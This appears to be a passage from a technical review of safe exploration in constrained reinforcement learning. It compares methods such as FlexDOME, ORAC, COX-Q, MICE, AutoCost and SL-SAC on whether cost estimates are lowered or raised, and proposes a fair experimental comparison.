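In OptPess-PrimalDual, the margins only have to cancel the total error across episodes. A positive-part guarantee is harder because the margin must cover the error in almost every episode. Zuo, Wang and He (2026), in *Near-Constant Strong Violation and Last-Iterate Convergence for Online CMDPs*, achieve such a guarantee with FlexDOME, which combines optimistic estimates with a margin that shrinks more slowly, as k^(−1/6). FlexDOME also adds an entropy bonus and a term that pulls λ towards zero, which damp oscillations that would otherwise exceed the margin.

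FlexDOME's positive-part violation grows only logarithmically with K, a much stronger result than the one Efroni and colleagues left open. Earlier multiplier methods achieved positive-part violation of order √K, but their guarantees covered only averaged policies. Multiplier methods that also guaranteed a good final policy had larger violations, of order K^(6/7) or K^0.93. FlexDOME also guarantees that, with suitable fixed settings and enough training, its final policy stays within budget and earns close to the best permitted reward.

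This safety slows learning. FlexDOME's regret grows as K^(5/6), so halving the average regret takes 64 times as many episodes, compared with four times as many under √K regret. In experiments on random problems with 20 states, Zuo and colleagues multiplied the margin by 10⁻⁵ because the theoretical value was too cautious. The algorithm still had almost no violations, and its regret was slightly higher than that of the best earlier method. However, the proof doesn't cover a margin that small. When they removed the entropy bonus and the pull on λ, the oscillations came back.

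Liu, Li and Yang (2026), in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Online Constrained MDPs*, ask instead how many episodes an agent needs before it can return a good policy. Their algorithm also lowers cost estimates, and it shifts the budget by a fixed amount, loosening it by ε/2 if the final policy may exceed the original budget by ε. The agent then needs about SAH³/ε² episodes to come within ε of the best permitted reward, which is as few as any algorithm can guarantee even without a constraint.

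If the final policy may not exceed the budget at all, the budget is tightened by slack × ε/(2H), where slack now means the slack of the safest policy. The number of episodes rises to about SAH⁵/(ε² × slack²), which also matches a known lower bound. The strict version thus takes about H²/slack² times as many episodes. In the three-state problem, the safest policy always moves and has a slack of 3, so the factor is 36/9 = 4. With a slack of 0.3, it would be 400.

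In the strict version, the zero-violation guarantee applies to the returned policy, which picks one of the training policies at random and follows it. Individual training policies may exceed the budget as long as others are far enough under it to compensate, so the guarantee doesn't rule out violations while the agent learns.

The table sets out the guarantees, all of which hold with high probability. OPDOP and LSVI-AE also need suitable features.

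| Method | Cost estimates | What the designer must know | Violation guaranteed |
|---|---|---|---|
| OptCMDP-bonus | Lowered | Only the budget | Positive-part, grows as √K |
| OptPrimalDual-CMDP | Lowered | A sufficient cap on λ | Signed, grows as √K |
| OPDOP | Lowered | The safety slack | Signed, grows as √K |
| LSVI-AE | Lowered | Only the limit at each step | Positive-part, grows as √K |
| OptPess-LP and DOPE | Raised | A strictly safe policy and its cost | None in any episode |
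| OptPess-PrimalDual | Lowered, with a shrinking margin | The safety slack | Signed, bounded |
| FlexDOME | Lowered, with a shrinking margin | The safety slack | Positive-part, nearly constant |
| Liu, Li and Yang, strict version | Lowered, with a fixed margin | The safety slack | None for the returned policy |

Only the methods that start from a known safe policy keep every episode within budget. ActSafe and SWEET, which explore under a budget before they learn a task, also rely on a safe starting policy and cautious cost estimates.

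### How a cost bonus combines with a curiosity bonus

In a Lagrangian objective, a bonus on the cost estimate acts on the policy just like a curiosity bonus. If the program adds kw to the reward and subtracts kw from the cost, each step pays

r + kw − λ(c − kw) = r − λc + k(1 + λ)w.

Lowering the costs therefore strengthens curiosity by a factor of 1 + λ. Adding a curiosity bonus after dividing the objective by 1 + λ has the same effect. In both cases, λ can't deter a dangerous action until kw is smaller than the action's cost. With k = 19 and Z = 26, as in the three-state problem, an action with a cost of 1 has to be tried about 9,300 times before λ can deter it.

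Raising the costs has the opposite effect, so the multiplier λ could reduce curiosity even where the agent has few data. With OptPess-LP's factors, the bonus for a poorly known pair would be (209 − 19λ)w, and the agent would seek novelty when λ is below 11 and avoid it when λ is above 11.

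## Bonuses on learned cost critics: what experiments show

The proofs use confidence widths calculated from visit counts. Neural networks have no such widths, so designers usually use disagreement between networks instead, as in ActSafe. They train several cost critics from different random starting weights, take the critics' mean as the cost estimate, and use their standard deviation σ to measure uncertainty. They can then raise or lower the estimate by a multiple of σ.

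Disagreement among cost critics does not bound their true error, because they can all be wrong in the same way. Li, Kooij and Spaan (2026) name this as the main limitation of COX-Q, their method in *Off-Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning with Constrained Optimistic Exploration*. COX-Q's critics all learn from a pooled set of predictions, which may make them too similar on unfamiliar inputs.

### Why the two kinds of error behave differently

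Even if a critic's errors average zero, it tends to underestimate the costs of the actions the agent picks. Suppose two actions both have a true cost of 10, and each estimate is equally likely to be 5 too high or 5 too low. The lower estimate is 5 in three cases out of four and 15 in the other, so it averages 7.5. With ten such actions, the lowest estimate is almost always 5.

An underestimate beside a hazard then spreads to the states leading there, because the critic learns the cost of a state partly from its own estimate for the next state. In a Lagrangian method, the policy maximises reward minus λ times cost, so a higher λ makes it more strongly favour states whose costs are underestimated.

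*Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration* measured this bias by comparing critics' estimates with the average discounted cost of 1,000 episodes. It tested PID control of the multiplier and constrained policy optimisation (CPO), which limits the estimated cost of each policy update directly. The critics in both methods consistently underestimated cost during training.

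When the critic underestimates a cost, the agent is drawn in and incurs costs that correct the estimate, but when the critic overestimates a cost, the agent stays away and may never get the data that would correct it. Suppose the corridor robot has a third corridor with a reward of 9 and a true cost of 20, but its critic estimates the cost at 60. At λ = 0.2, the third corridor appears to be worth 9 − 12 = −3, while the other two are worth 2. The robot never enters it, although its true value is 5. The robot would try it if the estimate fell below 35.

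### ORAC

In *Optimistic Exploration for Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, McCarthy, Marinescu and colleagues (2025) argue for lowering cost estimates. Their method, ORAC, builds on worst-case soft actor-critic (WCSAC), which limits the average cost of the worst episodes instead of the average over all episodes. To do this, WCSAC's cost critic predicts a distribution of possible costs.

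ORAC trains its main policy in the same way as WCSAC but uses a second policy to collect data. At each step, it shifts the main policy's average action in the direction that most increases

(mean reward + β_R σ_r) − λ′(mean cost − β_C σ_c),

where σ_r and σ_c measure disagreement among the reward and cost critics. The constants β_R and β_C set the amount of optimism, and "mean cost" refers to the worst-case estimate. The size of the shift is limited, and the limit falls to zero over training.

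The price λ′ also depends on the lowered cost:

λ′ = max(0, λ − (d − lowered cost)).

With λ = 3 and a budget of 10, a mean cost of 9 gives λ′ = 2. If disagreement lowers that cost to 8, λ′ falls to 1. Optimism therefore reduces both the estimated cost and the weight the explorer gives it. The formula also subtracts a cost from a weight, so its effect depends on the units used to measure cost.

The clearest test was a maze with two routes to a goal. The long route always had a cost of 4, while the short one had a cost of 2, or 20 if a hidden guard was present. The budget of 5 applied to the worst 5% of episodes, so only the long route was acceptable. McCarthy and colleagues trained each method with ten seeds for 500,000 steps.

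| Chance of a guard | WCSAC runs that found the long route | ORAC runs that found the long route |
|---|---|---|
| 15% | 60% | 100% |
| 10% | 30% | 80% |

In WCSAC's unsuccessful runs, the final policy took neither route. McCarthy and colleagues attribute this to WCSAC overestimating the cost of the long route, an error that optimism should correct. They had also put a small reward in one corner to encourage agents to explore the long route. SAC-Lagrangian, which limits only average cost, always took the short route. With a 15% chance of a guard, the short route's average cost is 4.7, which is within the budget of 5.

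Results in larger environments were less clear. The next table shows them for two Safety-Gymnasium navigation tasks, with a limit of 10 on the average cost of either the worst half or the worst quarter of episodes.

| Task and limited episodes | WCSAC: reward; worst-case cost | ORAC: reward; worst-case cost |
|---|---|---|
| Goal, worst half | 33.8; 8.7 | 34.2; 8.9 |
| Goal, worst quarter | 32.1; 10.6 | 32.8; 10.0 |
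| Button, worst half | 14.2; 11.9 | 13.9; 9.6 |
| Button, worst quarter | 10.1; 11.4 | 11.2; 12.7 |

ORAC met the limit in three of the four settings and WCSAC in one, but every difference is smaller than the spread in the results. In a simulated building with random power cuts, both methods met the limit, and ORAC earned more reward (−1,299 against −1,418). During power cuts, the temperature was outside the comfort band 65% of the time with ORAC and 70% with WCSAC.

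These comparisons don't isolate the effect of lowering the cost estimate, because WCSAC also lacks ORAC's reward bonus. McCarthy and colleagues varied β_C on the button task, where the worst-case cost was 14.3 at β_C = 0.5, 9.6 at 1 and 10.3 at 1.5. They didn't test zero or a negative value, which would have shown whether optimism about cost helps. They also state that ORAC aims for a safe final policy but doesn't guarantee safety during training.

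### COX-Q

COX-Q addresses safety during training by limiting how much exploration can raise cost. It treats the direction and size of an exploratory change in action separately.

While the estimated cost is within the limit, the explorer moves towards higher optimistic reward. (The paper's text says that only reward counts here, but its pseudocode still subtracts λ times cost.) When the estimated cost is above the limit, the explorer starts from the reward gradient minus λ times the gradient of the lowered cost, then adjusts this direction so that the step neither raises the lowered cost nor reduces optimistic reward.

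Suppose an action consists of two numbers that have equal variance. The reward gradient is (3, 1), the cost gradient is (1, 0) and λ = 1. The combined direction is (2, 1), which would raise cost. COX-Q removes the cost-raising part and moves along (0, 1), which raises reward without changing cost. At λ = 5, the combined direction is (−2, 1), which would lower both cost and reward. COX-Q changes it to (−0.5, 1.5), which still lowers cost but leaves reward unchanged.

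The step size depends on the mean cost estimate, without the optimistic reduction. If 2 units of budget remain and cost rises by 4 per unit of movement, the explorer can move at most 0.5 units. If the estimate is already over budget and the step would raise it further, the explorer stays at the main policy's action. A separate update reduces the maximum step when recently measured costs exceed the limit.

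COX-Q makes the opposite adjustment during learning. Each critic predicts a set of quantiles, which are points along the distribution of possible costs. COX-Q pools these predictions across critics and discards the lowest to counteract underestimation. On navigation tasks, where costs are rare, discarding too many predictions slowed learning, so Li and colleagues instead used a high cost estimate based on the worst outcomes.

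The COX-Q experiments covered four robots with speed limits and five navigation tasks, using ten seeds. COX-Q kept training costs near or below the limit in the speed tasks, while the other methods that reuse past data exceeded it in at least one. The paper gives that limit as 5 in one place and 25 in another. Replacing COX-Q's exploration rule with ORAC's raised training costs.

On the navigation tasks, the exploration rule made little difference. Reward and cost gradients conflicted in fewer than 10% of the first 200,000 steps, so the two rules usually chose similar actions. All versions underestimated cost early in training and exceeded the cost limit. Li and colleagues conclude that when costs are rare, the main obstacle is this underestimation rather than the way the agent explores.

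The last experiment used a driving simulator. The table compares COX-Q with a method that combines ORAC's exploration rule and COX-Q's critics, and with CAL, which raises cost estimates and has no optimistic exploration. Training events are collisions and driving off the road. The test figures are out of 2,000 drives, and a timeout means the car failed to reach its goal within 60 seconds.

| Scenario | CAL: training events; test collisions; timeouts | ORAC exploration: training events; test collisions; timeouts | COX-Q: training events; test collisions; timeouts |
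|---|---|---|---|
| Overtaking | 1,544; 186; 1 | 3,215; 97; 887 | 1,665; 99; 0 |
| Intersection | 739; 23; 1 | 3,589; 18; 12 | 1,123; 12; 0 |
| T-junction | 1,675; 36; 17 | 3,837; 28; 86 | 1,794; 21; 5 |

Bounding exploration reduced dangerous events in training by 48% to 69% compared with ORAC's rule. But CAL had fewer such events than COX-Q in every scenario, so even bounded optimism may have made training more dangerous while reducing collisions afterwards. This is weak evidence for a general trade-off, because CAL uses different critics and each method had only one training run.

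### MICE

*Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration* takes the opposite approach with a method called MICE, which adds an "intrinsic cost" near states where the agent has come to harm. MICE stores the unsafe states that the previous policy visited and compares each new state with its ten nearest neighbours in this memory. The intrinsic cost is

√(sum of ξ / (distance² + ξ)),

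with ξ = 0.001. If all ten neighbours are identical to the new state, the intrinsic cost is √10, or about 3.2. At a distance of 0.1 from each, it is 0.95, and at a distance of 1 it is 0.1. The program then rescales these values and multiplies them by a weight. The weight rises when the critic underestimates measured cost and falls when it overestimates it, and a discount makes the weight fade over training.

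MICE raises cost estimates where the agent has a record of harm, not where data are scarce, so its estimate isn't pessimistic in the sense used in the proofs. An unfamiliar room with no remembered hazard nearby gets almost no extra cost, so MICE could work alongside a curiosity bonus without cancelling it. However, MICE gives no warning of a hazard unlike any the agent has encountered.

The tests covered four navigation tasks and four robots with speed limits, with a cost budget of 25, ten million training steps and six seeds. The baselines included PID control and two methods designed for zero violations, Saute and Simmer. In the speed tasks, MICE, Saute and Simmer all stayed within budget throughout training, and MICE earned the most reward of the three. MICE's cost estimates were also closer to the true values than those of the baselines. Using the higher of two cost critics' estimates,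 a simpler remedy, reduced the underestimation but didn't remove it.

In an ablation of MICE, replacing the intrinsic cost with a constant of 3, 5 or 15 lowered reward in every case, and a constant of 5 led to more violations than a constant of 3. A constant raises the estimated cost of every policy, which has much the same effect as a smaller budget, but it doesn't help the policy distinguish dangerous actions from safe ones. The ablation therefore supports placing extra cost near known hazards, but it doesn't compare MICE with an increase based on disagreement between critics.

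MICE also has a proven bound on how far one policy update can exceed the budget. This bound is lower than CPO's by the new policy's expected total intrinsic cost. But with the discount factor and step limit used in the experiments, it allows an excess of about 1,400 times the largest average cost advantage in any state, minus that intrinsic cost, so the experiments are much stronger evidence than the bound.

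### AutoCost

He, Zhao and Liu (2023), in *AutoCost*, also add cost near hazards, but they use a search to set the amount. They started from the finding that CPO and PPO-Lagrangian met a cost limit of 0.5 on a navigation task, but still had some violations after training had settled when the limit was zero.

With a cost limit of −1, CPO reached zero violations but lost much of its reward, and PPO-Lagrangian behaved much as it had with a limit of zero. He and colleagues then gave the agent a cost for every movement towards the nearest hazard, so that going from 1 metre away to 0.7 metres had a cost of 0.3. With this cost, CPO had zero violations but poor reward, while PPO-Lagrangian got close to zero violations with satisfactory reward.

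AutoCost searches for a better rule among neural networks with 41 parameters, each of which calculates an added cost from the hazard sensor readings. It starts with 50 random networks, trains agents with each, keeps the best 10% and makes altered copies of those for the next stage. It ranks the networks by the original safety cost, so a network can't score well by producing low added costs. Once more than 10% of the networks produce agents with zero violations, AutoCost ranks those networks by reward.

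No network achieved zero violations in the first stage, but a growing number did in later stages. In the final tests, agents trained with the selected cost had zero violations after training in every environment and earned reward comparable to the baselines'. These tests included robots, tasks and obstacles that were not part of the search. He and colleagues attribute the improvement partly to frequent cost signals that depend on nearby hazards.

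Even if the trained agent commits no violations, the search for its cost function takes about 700 training runs (two algorithms, 50 candidates and seven stages), many of them unsafe. This is practical in a simulator, but for real hardware the designer would need to run the search in simulation and transfer the resulting cost function.

### Curiosity about the cost itself

A curiosity bonus can also reward an agent for learning about harm. Huang, Zambelli and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Gentle Object Manipulation with Curiosity-Driven Deep Reinforcement Learning*, used such a bonus to teach a robot hand to touch objects gently. In one task, the hand had to press a block with at least 5 newtons of force.

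They defined an impact m as the increase in measured force from one step to the next, and gave the robot a penalty of

m / (1 + e^(−2(m − 2))).

An increase of 1 newton has a penalty of 0.12, while an increase of 4 newtons has a penalty of 3.9. With only the task reward and this penalty, the robot learned to avoid all contact. It was penalized for contact before it ever earned the task reward, so it never discovered that some contact was worthwhile.

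Rewarding surprise about the robot's next state got it out of this trap, but rewarding surprise about the penalty worked better. Five networks learned to predict the penalty, and the robot received a bonus when the actual penalty was unlikely according to their combined prediction. The bonus started only after the networks had trained for 20,000 steps in simulation or 8,000 on the real robot.

Huang and colleagues limited this bonus because a violent impact could otherwise pay off simply by being hard to predict. If s is the surprise and p is the size of the penalty, the combined signal is

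a·s − (1 − a)·p.

The weight a is close to 1 for small penalties and close to 0 for large ones. Suppose a hard impact has a penalty p = 4 and a bonus s = 10. Without the weight, the robot would gain 10 − 4 = 6. With a = 0.02, it gets 0.02 × 10 − 4 = −3.8. A light touch with p = 0.1, s = 2 and a = 0.9 still earns 0.9 × 2 − 0.1 = 1.7. The robot therefore learns a lot about light contact and only needs to know that hard impacts are bad.

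With the bonus limited to lower penalties, the agent reportedly made frequent but gentle contact during exploration. Allowing the bonus at higher penalties made the task easier to learn but increased the average impact force.

Huang and colleagues added the robot hand's rewards and penalties together, without a cost budget or multiplier. Their formula cancels most of the penalty for light contact. If that cancellation grew with λ in a CMDP version, raising λ would do little to discourage many small impacts. To avoid this, the CMDP version would need to leave the cost term whole and add only a·s to the reward.

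### Measured or estimated cost in the dual update

The dual update can use the agent's measured cost or the cost critic's estimate. Suppose the budget is 25, the true cost is 40 and the critic estimates 20. Using the estimate lowers λ by 5 times the step size even though the agent is over budget, while using the measured cost raises λ by 15 times the step size.

Keswani, Jain and Bhattacharyya (2026), in *Safe Langevin Soft Actor Critic*, use measured cost for this reason. They criticise WCSAC because its critic can underestimate the worst outcomes early in training, which keeps λ too low to prevent them. Their method, SL-SAC, updates λ using the average cost of the worst recent episodes. Suppose the budget is 25, and eight recent episodes cost 10 each and two cost 60 each. The overall average of 20 would lower λ, but the worst five episodes average 30, so SL-SAC raises it.

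Updating the multiplier λ with measured costs also keeps bonuses from affecting it. If a program lowers cost estimates to encourage exploration and updates λ with them, λ can fall while real costs are over budget. If it raises the estimates, λ can rise while real costs are under budget. The version of MICE with PID control includes the intrinsic cost in its multiplier update, so a real cost of 22 with an added cost of 6 would count as 28 and raise λ. Until the added cost fades, the effective limit on real costs is lower than the one the designer set.

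SL-SAC met a budget of 25 on all ten Safety-Gymnasium tasks, with five seeds each, and had the lowest or joint-lowest cost on seven. WCSAC met the budget on nine. But SL-SAC also differs in adding random noise to its reward critics' updates to encourage exploration, and Keswani and colleagues didn't compare the two kinds of dual update with everything else equal. The case for using measured cost in the dual update therefore rests mainly on the argument about critic errors.

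In the SL-SAC experiments, applying the reward critic's noise to the cost critic as well made cost estimates less stable and safety less consistent. This suggests that designers should be careful about applying an exploration technique to both critics. SL-SAC keeps λ fixed for the first 100,000 steps, which would be risky with a curiosity bonus.

Averages of measured cost over the worst episodes are noisy when those episodes are rare. With a limit on the worst 5%, only one episode in a record of 20 counts. The critic's estimates are also harder to trust here, since Keswani and colleagues' bound on its error is about three times as large for the worst 5% as for the worst half.

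The second drawback arises in methods with a separate exploring policy. If the explorer's average cost is 30 and the main policy's is 20, using measured training cost to update λ raises it and makes the main policy more cautious than the budget requires. COX-Q handles this by using measured cost to limit exploration steps and estimated cost to update λ. Running the main policy for a few episodes without exploration would also provide a measured cost for updating λ, but would require extra data.

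### A fair comparison of optimism and pessimism

None of these experiments directly compares raising cost estimates with lowering them. ORAC and WCSAC differ in their reward bonus as well as their treatment of cost, and MICE uses a memory of past hazards instead of uncertainty. COX-Q lowers its cost estimates when it explores and raises them when it learns, so the sign of the adjustment is a separate choice for exploration and for learning.

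A fair test would train the same set of critics in every run and use

mean cost + kσ,

with k = −1, 0 or 1. The designer would set k separately for exploration and for learning, which gives nine combinations. The reward bonus, the limit on exploratory steps, the budget and the amount of data would stay the same, and all versions would update λ with the measured cost of the main policy.

The dual update must stay the same because lowering the cost by σ acts on the policy like a curiosity bonus of λσ, as with the bonuses in the proofs. If λ depends only on measured cost and the critics' training targets don't change, the two versions should behave identically. A benefit from optimism about cost could then simply mean that the agent needed more curiosity. To check this, the comparison should include an agent with k = 0 and a larger reward bonus.

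The tasks should cover both overestimated and underestimated costs. In the guarded maze, a safe route can look too dangerous, which favours lowering the cost estimates. A second maze could have a route that looks safe because its hazard is rare, which would favour raising them. Experimenters should report cost during training separately from the final policy's cost, since the driving experiment suggests that the same method can do worse on one and better on the other.
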